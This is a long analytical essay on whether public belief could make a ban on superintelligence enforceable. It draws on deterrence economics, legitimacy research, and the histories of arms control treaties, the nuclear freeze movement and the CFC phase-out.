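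Political leaders could also shape public opinion on policy. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people form many of their opinions on unfamiliar subjects by following politicians and commentators they trust. If so, a president who feared superintelligence might create public support for a ban, and researchers who found opinion and policy moving together could wrongly conclude that opinion had caused the policy. ControlAI accepts part of this argument. It approaches journalists because it thinks most people rely on sources they trust to decide which issues deserve attention.

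A policy that depends on a few leaders can end when they leave power, as President Biden's executive order on AI did when Trump took office. A ban would have to outlast several changes of government, and legislators would have to fund inspectors every year. In PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, public awareness and support come first and are meant to make politicians feel responsible for starting treaty negotiations. A few leaders could probably impose a ban sooner than a mass movement could, but they would need public support to keep it in force and to persuade people inside AI companies to report breaches.

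### When a company would obey

Suppose a ban has passed. A company that cares only about money will compare what it could gain by breaking the law with what it expects to lose. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that offenders make this kind of calculation, as people do in any other economic choice. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the large literature that followed. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a company when

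*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain.

A fine of $1 million could not deter a company that expected to gain $10 billion, even if detection were certain. A $25 billion fine would deter it if the chance of detection were 50 per cent, because the expected loss would be $12.5 billion. At 30 per cent, the expected loss would be only $7.5 billion, and the company would go ahead.

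Governments cannot raise *F* without limit because, as Polinsky and Shavell note, nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. A start-up with $100 million would risk only $100 million in pursuit of the same $10 billion, so no fine could deter it. Prison is one alternative. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them. Dissolution has the same limit as a fine, since a company can lose no more than it is worth, but executives may fear prison even if their company has little money.

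Economists have often used this model to argue for high fines and little detection. If offenders care only about the average loss, doubling the fine and halving the chance of detection deters them equally well and saves money on inspectors. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the best policy lets some harmful acts go ahead because preventing all of them would cost too much. This approach makes sense for illegal parking, but not for a breach that could kill everyone, since nobody could then impose a fine. For a ban, *p* must therefore be the probability of catching the company before it finishes the model.

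Research on crime also suggests that people respond more to the risk of being caught than the simple inequality implies. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler agrees, and cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30 per cent has little or no effect. Most of this evidence concerns individuals and ordinary crimes. A company with a legal department may calculate more carefully, and Tyler says that deterrence works better for economic crimes such as burglary than for crimes committed in anger. He also recommends concentrating enforcement on the most likely offenders, which is easier when only a few companies can train a frontier model.

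Public belief could change all three terms in the inequality. It would affect *p* mainly through people inside the company. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 per cent. If growing fear of superintelligence raised each person's chance to one in 100, the chance of exposure would rise to 87 per cent. A company could reduce this by hiring people who thought the danger was exaggerated, or by telling most of the staff very little. Even so, a small change in employees' beliefs could do as much to expose a project as an expensive monitoring system.

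Belief could raise *F* because frightened legislators would accept penalties that now seem absurd, and it could make courts more willing to impose them. Polinsky and Shavell note that juries may be less likely to convict when the punishment is severe, and a jury that thought superintelligence was science fiction would probably hesitate to convict an engineer facing 20 years in prison.

*G* could fall if customers refused to buy from a company that had broken the ban, if investors withdrew, or if its best researchers left. If the company's directors came to believe in the danger, they might see no gain in breaking the ban, and penalties would hardly be needed to deter them. But *G* could rise if every other company complied, because the one that cheated would have no competitors.

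These changes may be enough together when none is enough alone. Suppose *G* is $10 billion, *p* is 20 per cent and *F* is $5 billion, so the expected penalty is $1 billion. Growing public alarm then halves the gain to $5 billion, raises the chance of detection to 50 per cent and persuades legislators to increase the penalty to $12 billion. The expected penalty is now $6 billion, which is more than the company would gain by cheating. If any one of the three figures had stayed the same, the company would still have broken the law.

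### Obeying without being watched

The inequality cannot explain why most people obey most laws even when nobody is watching. Tyler describes deterrence as a costly way to get small improvements in compliance. In one study he cites, people's estimates of the risk of punishment explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. He finds that legitimacy has more influence. When people think an authority has the right to make a rule, they feel a duty to obey it and are more willing to report those who don't.

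The political scientist Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, uses the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for obeying a legal requirement out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. People are more likely to do this if the government keeps its promises, uses fair procedures, and can and will punish those who benefit from the rule without obeying it. In Australia in the 1970s, for example, workers whose employers deducted tax from their pay protested against a system that made evasion easy for richer people.

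This applies to AI companies, which often say they would slow down if their rivals did. Such a company might obey a ban willingly, but only while it trusted inspectors to catch rivals that broke it. It would care about punishment mainly as a guarantee that it wouldn't lose to a rival that cheated. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, say much the same about taxpayers, who may fear detection but care more that the authorities will catch and punish those who don't pay.

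Levi and colleagues tested part of this theory with a survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Those who thought their government was trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey measured whether people said they should obey, so we can't infer from it whether they did, or how a board of directors would behave with $10 billion at stake. Legitimacy seems more likely to influence the engineers, who would gain less from a breach and could report it.

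People may also obey a ban they consider legitimate even if they don't believe AI is dangerous. An engineer who thinks superintelligence would be safe may still comply because an elected legislature passed the ban after hearing both sides. Tyler says people judge authorities largely by whether they let those affected state their case, apply the rules consistently and explain their decisions. If inspectors closed one company and ignored another whose owner was friendly with the president, the ban could lose support even among people who feared AI.

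Fines may weaken people's sense of duty, because people can start to treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Tyler thinks fair enforcement can avoid this, and describes an experiment in which police trained in fair treatment patrolled high-crime areas intensively. Crime fell and the police gained legitimacy.

### What kind of belief would be enough?

Public belief could make a ban on superintelligence enforceable if it met eight conditions:

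1. **It is strong.** People would accept the costs of a ban, such as slower medical research and lower share prices. Telling a pollster that AI is worrying costs nothing.
2. **It is salient.** Enough people would change their vote over AI to decide elections, even when they disagreed with the candidate about taxes or immigration.
3. **It is commonly known.** Politicians, engineers and directors can see that their fear is widely shared, so they don't all wait for somebody else to speak first.
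4. **Decision-makers hold it.** These include the legislators who set the inspectors' budget, the judges and juries who hear the cases, and the company staff who could report a breach.
5. **Rivals share it.** If another major power is unconvinced, a frightened government may still decide that it has to build superintelligence first.
6. **It comes early enough.** The law must take effect while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips, and before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model.
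7. **It lasts.** Support must survive changes of government and long periods in which nothing goes wrong, as American support for alcohol prohibition did not.
8. **It is aimed at something observable.** Voters and legislators must back a rule about chips, training runs or other things that inspectors can check. A demand for "safe AI" would give inspectors nothing to measure.

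## What do treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show?

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the closest precedents for a ban on superintelligence, because governments wanted them for their power while many people thought they threatened civilisation. The treaties on these weapons are a rough test of whether belief in a danger is enough to control it. Sometimes no agreement followed even though nearly everyone was afraid, and sometimes rivals let inspectors into their military bases while most voters paid little attention.

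### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment, and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

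The plan's designers thought this would make breaches easy to recognise. Inspectors who found a government running an enrichment plant wouldn't have to prove what it was for, because only the authority could legally run one. The proposed AI treaty similarly presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

Most people in 1946 already believed that an atomic war would be terrible. But the plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while America still had bombs and knew how to make more. Soviet negotiators wanted America to destroy its bombs first, with inspection to come later. President Truman refused to disarm until he was sure that nobody else could build the weapon, and America exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten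 votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American and British aircraft soon collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites this example in arguing that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to detect.

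Historians still disagree about whether the United States or the Soviet Union negotiated sincerely over the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb and might have rejected any terms. Both governments knew the bomb was terrible and concluded that it would be dangerous to let only the other have it. The episode shows that fear of a weapon can be a reason to build it, but it doesn't test the stronger belief that Yudkowsky and Soares want leaders to hold, which is that the weapon would kill its own maker.

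### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

People began to fear the fallout from nuclear tests in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill and one died. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk. From 1958, researchers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and showed that the amount of strontium-90 in them was rising. In November 1961 an estimated 50,000 American women joined a one-day strike against testing.

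The governments first tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. They could detect explosions in the air from far away, but seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so America wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) said the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection and that the two sides now disagreed about whether to allow seven inspections or three. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) opens his warnings about AI arms control with this dispute.

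Negotiators never settled the number. They left underground tests out of the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. By 12 September, when Kennedy urged the Senate to approve the treaty, more than 90 governments had signed it. In polls that month, about 80 per cent of Americans favoured the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

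Campaigners can reasonably claim some credit, since they had kept testing a public issue for years and helped to win support for the treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. When a reporter asked Kennedy in March 1963 whether he still hoped for a treaty, he said he was persisting because nuclear weapons might spread to more countries, and mentioned contamination only afterwards.

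America, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. France and China did not sign, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty is still in force. A comprehensive test ban that states began signing in 1996 has never taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

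The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The two superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground, and kept building warheads. With the fallout largely gone, the protests faded. Public alarm had led to a law against fallout, which people could measure in their children's teeth, and the superpowers adapted to it while continuing their weapons programmes. Politicians could respond to alarm about AI in the same way, by banning something visible, such as deepfakes, while companies kept training stronger models.

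### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its nuclear materials. In return, members could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

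| Year | Kennedy's forecast | Actual number of nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 6, or 7 with Israel |
| 2026 | none | 9 |

(Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.) The treaty is not the only reason for the difference. Kennedy was warning of what might happen without a test ban, so he had a reason to choose a high number. Many countries that could have built a bomb already had American or Soviet protection, and in the 1970s America put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their work on one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

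The treaty barely restrained the countries that already had weapons. The world's stock of warheads rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to 12,187, according to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). But it is still falling only because America and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. All nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

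The treaty is also in political trouble. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. This time the members apparently failed to agree because the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

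Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban by force. SIPRI thinks the Israeli and American attacks undermined their own aim, because they led to the end of the International Atomic Energy Agency's continuous monitoring of Iran's nuclear sites. Bombing a secret data centre would destroy the chips in it, but the country might likewise expel the inspectors watching its other data centres.

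### Inspections between rivals

The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspection for four decades, then accepted it within a few years under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy them. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

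Under New START, each country regularly declared how many missiles and bombers it had and where they were, and each missile had its own identifying number. Inspectors could travel to a base at short notice up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, they picked one missile, and the hosts opened it to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors compared the count with the declared number. Because the hosts didn't know in advance which missile they would have to open, a false declaration about any of them was risky. Each country also used satellites to look for missiles outside the declared sites.

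The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections. They didn't trust each other, but each wanted to know what the other had and to avoid paying for an unlimited arms race. The inspections show that a government can open its most sensitive bases to a rival without revealing everything in them. AI companies and armies would want the same protection in any inspection of their data centres.

The system worked only while both governments wanted it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that when the treaty expired in February 2026, America and Russia were left without a mutual limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. They also mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

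President Trump had rejected a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits, and his administration wanted a new agreement that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says no negotiations had begun by December. The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen in November but promised only a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Good inspection methods had enabled rivals to keep an agreement but had not given either side a reason to renew it.

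### Biological and chemical weapons

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and that they resist limits on weapons of high military value even when those weapons could cause great harm. Biological weapons seemed horrible and not very useful, because disease spreads unpredictably and may reach the attacker's own troops. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of it.

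The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspection agency. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

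Another defector, Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's deputy head. He later wrote that he had assumed America was hiding a programme of its own, and that he changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991 and finding no sign of one. He had reasons to justify himself, but his account suggests that inspections can both catch cheats and show an honest state's rivals that they have no programme to match. Without inspections, America's decision to disarm had not convinced the people running the Soviet programme.

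Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 America rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching determined cheats. According to SIPRI, the convention had 190 members at the end of 2025, when procedural deadlock again prevented them from agreeing on how to strengthen it.

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has an inspectorate. Members must declare their stocks and weapons factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch them being destroyed. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, about 240 in a normal year, to check that they aren't making weapons. A member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years.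 By 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. SIPRI calls the convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties.

Syria repeatedly broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, America threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not declare everything. The OPCW's investigators later found that government forces had used chemical weapons on several occasions since 2014. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, so the findings led to little punishment. In 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, its successor promised to help dismantle what was left. The OPCW has also confirmed that a riot-control agent, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, was present on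 battlefields in Ukraine.

Inspections probably explain part of why the chemical convention did better than the biological one, but the treaties also differ in other ways. The chemical convention arrived after the Cold War, when America and Russia both had ageing stocks that were dangerous to store and of little military use. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological convention at the height of its rivalry with America. Inspectors also confirmed that countries had destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, which is easier than finding hidden ones. Syria's violations were eventually detected, but punishment was ineffective.

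A treaty can survive violations like Syria's and still do a great deal of good, but a ban on superintelligence could not if a single breach could kill everybody.

### The nuclear freeze movement

The largest test of whether public fear can stop an arms race was the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper, and support for it grew quickly as President Reagan increased military spending. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it.

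Polls usually found that more than 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze by both sides. But support fell well below half when pollsters asked people to suppose the Soviet Union could cheat undetected or would end up ahead. Most people wanted a mutual, verifiable freeze and did not want the United States to stop alone. Many AI companies describe their own position in the same way.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed an amended version by 278 to 149, but the resolution was not binding. Later that month the House voted money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate blocked the freeze in October by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze. Reagan opposed it and won 49 of the 50 states.

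Large majorities told pollsters they wanted a freeze, but many of the same people voted for Reagan, who opposed one. They may have cared more about the economy or trusted him to negotiate from strength. Legislators could also vote for the freeze resolution to satisfy campaigners and then vote for the missile, since the two votes did not formally conflict. A campaign against superintelligence could likewise win polls and symbolic votes without affecting any training run.

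Scholars disagree about whether the movement influenced the treaties of 1987 and 1991. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest pushed the Reagan administration to open arms talks sooner than it otherwise would have. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the wider movement, including the huge protests in Europe, much of the credit for changing American and Soviet policy. Reagan's admirers argue that his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate and that a freeze would have removed the pressure. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending.

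The sequence of events fits all these accounts. In November 1981, as protests grew in Europe, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union removed its own. Moscow refused, as many people had expected, but Gorbachev accepted much the same terms six years later. Reagan himself also felt strongly about nuclear war. In October 1983, after watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

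The freeze movement probably made talks more attractive to a president already inclined to hold them. But it never got a freeze, and the first treaty came seven years after Forsberg's proposal. A similar delay would probably be too long for AI.

### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers are not bound by any treaty that forbids it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that part of the reason is moral. Protest movements and countries without the bomb gradually made its use seem unacceptable, even to leaders who would have preferred to treat it as an ordinary weapon. She relied largely on records of American decisions in four wars. In 1953, for example, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a taboo on atomic weapons and wanted to get rid of it.

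In her account, leaders at first had to weigh the political damage from breaking the taboo. Later, many came to feel that a civilised country didn't do such a thing, and they stopped seriously considering it.

The rival explanation is deterrence, which holds that nuclear states hold back because they fear retaliation from the country they attack or from its allies. Deterrence explains well why America and the Soviet Union never attacked each other. It explains less well why nuclear states did not use the bomb against countries that had neither a bomb nor a nuclear protector, such as Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. A sceptic can answer that America was winning easily with ordinary weapons, and that a nuclear attack would have encouraged other countries to build bombs. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders also had to consider how Moscow or Beijing might respond.

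Opinion research suggests that the taboo is weak among the public. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans imagined a war with Iran where an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed two million civilians. People answering a survey don't bear a president's responsibility, so leaders may still feel a taboo that most voters don't. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody can measure how much each contributes.

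The taboo against using nuclear weapons is under strain. SIPRI reports that several nuclear states are giving these weapons a larger role in their strategies and lowering the threshold for using them. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders still repeated in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The taboo on using nuclear weapons is encouraging for AI because it shows that a shared belief can restrain powerful states without inspectors. But it didn't stop nine countries from building the weapons. A taboo on superintelligence would have to apply to building it, and would have to form much faster than the nuclear taboo, which took years to develop after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

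### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Ferguson argues for AI arms control by comparing the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb. Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, and he thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably fear a crippling cyber-attack while America has such models and they don't. They might respond by trying to seize control of Taiwan and its chip factories. To avoid this, he wants the two countries to use their joint lead to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the bomb. He also wants a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

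This plan would not ban superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the five recognised nuclear powers to keep improving their weapons, and an AI version could likewise leave the two leading countries free to race to build superintelligence. The plan could still help, because a later ban would be easier to negotiate with fewer competitors.

Ferguson's argument about timing is also doubtful. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but expects China to want them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, but it rejected the Baruch Plan and built a bomb. China might decide differently if it feared losing control of AI, but that motive would be new, so his comparison with the 1940s is not evidence for it.

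Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) come close to the opposite conclusion in another Hoover publication, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. They call past arms control "not a very good template" and point out that companies control advanced AI, whereas governments controlled the bomb. They consider the record of universal controls bad, and find both the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging. They say past successes depended on each side understanding the other's security needs and on both agreeing which checks were practical. Even then, America and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the test ban of 1963, and only after the worst of the confrontation had passed. Zelikow and colleagues recommend that America and its allies first build a joint defence against hostile uses of AI.

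The chemical convention already sends inspectors into private factories, which weakens the point about companies. The criticism of that convention is also too harsh, given how many weapons its members destroyed. But 18 years is far too long to wait for a compute limit that might last only one to four years. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

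Sharing a technology in return for restraint has risks as well. Zelikow and colleagues mention, but do not endorse, the idea that leading countries could share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept controls. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 applied the same idea to nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the programme's equipment and trained staff later helped countries to build bombs. An AI programme would be safer if members could use a model over the internet without receiving its weights, but the programme would still have to stop them from using the model to develop stronger ones.

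The biological and chemical weapons conventions both forbid developing weapons, so Péczeli's (2024) view that arms control can manage competition in new technologies but not limit their development is too sweeping. However, the conventions leave most biology and chemistry alone, while the proposed AI treaty would restrict general research on how to train AI more efficiently. None of these weapons treaties offers a precedent for that.

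The most important limitation of these treaties is that none of them got rival great powers to give up a weapon they thought decisive. The powers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but kept testing underground. They cut their nuclear arsenals but kept enough to destroy each other. They renounced biological and chemical weapons when they already had nuclear ones, and even then the Soviet Union cheated. Superintelligence would be easier to give up than nuclear weapons if leaders believed nobody could control it, because they would then see no military value in it. But each government would still need evidence that its rivals had given it up too. Soviet scientists went on making anthrax partly because they didn't believe America had stopped.

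| Case | What it limited | How a breach would show | Who believed what | How far it held, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | International ownership and inspection | Wide fear of the bomb; each power feared the other's more | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in air, space and water | Fallout and other signs detectable from abroad | Public feared fallout; leaders feared war and the spread of weapons | Original parties stopped these tests but continued underground |
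| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear states | Checks on nuclear materials | Leaders feared 15 to 25 nuclear states | Nine nuclear states; three failed review conferences in a row |
| START treaties, 1991–2026 | Long-range nuclear forces | Declarations, satellites, visits to bases | Rivals distrusted each other but wanted predictability | Large cuts; expired without a successor |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspectors; defectors exposed the Soviet programme | America saw little military value; Soviet insiders suspected American cheating | Huge Soviet violation; still no inspectors |
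| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections, including private plants | Major powers saw little use for old stocks | All declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Freeze proposal, 1980 | Testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | Never settled | Over 70 per cent support, if mutual and verifiable | Never adopted; influence on later treaties disputed |
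| Nuclear taboo | Use in war | Obvious to everyone | Leaders felt moral disgust, feared retaliation, or both | No use since 1945 |

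## Which civilian technologies have been banned or given up?

People want the better medicines and cheaper services that AI may provide, but they rarely want nerve gas for its own sake. Koonin thinks this makes a limit on AI harder to sustain than a limit on weapons, because the people opposing the limit would include cancer doctors, farmers and teachers as well as AI companies. Civilian technologies are a better test of his argument than weapons. People have given up quite a few useful ones, but usually because they had a good substitute or because few people badly wanted the technology.

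### Lists of abandoned technologies

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. In an online comment, he said he had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more study. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the subject, shows that the causes varied. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of the cost and the danger. Maas thinks only a few cases were due to treaties, public pressure, a country's reputation or real concern about risk.

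The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three they have investigated: nuclear power, artificially cooling the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

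AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, describes what these three cases have in common. Social disapproval was powerful when regulation backed it up. Scientists had the most influence while a technology was new. Opponents cited past disasters for decades. Regulators were cautious partly because people would blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good.

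Neither collection shows how often restraint works. Both were assembled by searching for restraint, so they leave out technologies that people tried to stop and couldn't. They also include technologies that nobody had much reason to build. Korzekwa doubts his own three cases mainly because it isn't clear who would have made money. Faster Covid-19 vaccines might have been worth trillions of dollars to society, but a drug company would have kept little of that.

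There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but mostly forget the technologies that nobody built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Drago makes a similar objection to Mechanize's claim that nobody can forgo a technology that offers a decisive advantage. If giving up a technology proves that it wasn't decisive, no example could refute the claim. It would be fairer to judge each technology by how valuable it looked before anyone knew whether people would give it up.

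By that test, the machines of the Industrial Revolution may be the closest match to AI. To keep them for itself, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machinery. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), smugglers frequently took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, and the government then gave up and repealed the laws. The case shows that one country can't keep a very valuable technology to itself for long. It doesn't test a limit that all the main countries wanted, because other countries were eager to have the machines.

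### CFCs and the ozone layer

The most successful ban on a useful product is probably the one on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans before any law restricted them, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most of them. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

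Public belief therefore came before regulation, at least in the United States. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. But governments signed the treaty before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They acted on a well-supported theory and strengthened the treaty as the evidence improved. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and other countries had to stop by 2010.

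Substitutes made it much easier to limit CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide limit would stop competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. UNEP's *Article 4*, in its original version, required members to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A country that refused to join would lose much of its export market for CFCs, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The draft AI treaty by researchers at MIRI would put similar pressure on non-members by denying them chips.

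Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one chemical, CFC-11, in the air had been falling more slowly than expected since 2013. CFC-11 has no natural source, so somebody was probably making it. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half of the extra emissions to eastern China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* suggests that some foam makers may have used CFC-11 because they did not want to switch to the second generation of substitutes when the first was becoming restricted in 2013.

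The findings led the Chinese government to crack down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes (Scimex, *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*). Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that the ozone layer's recovery had probably not been substantially delayed.

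The Montreal Protocol could survive about five years of cheating because CFCs do their damage gradually and stay in the air, where anyone can measure them. Secret AI training leaves no such trace, and a compute limit might last less than five years without controls on research.

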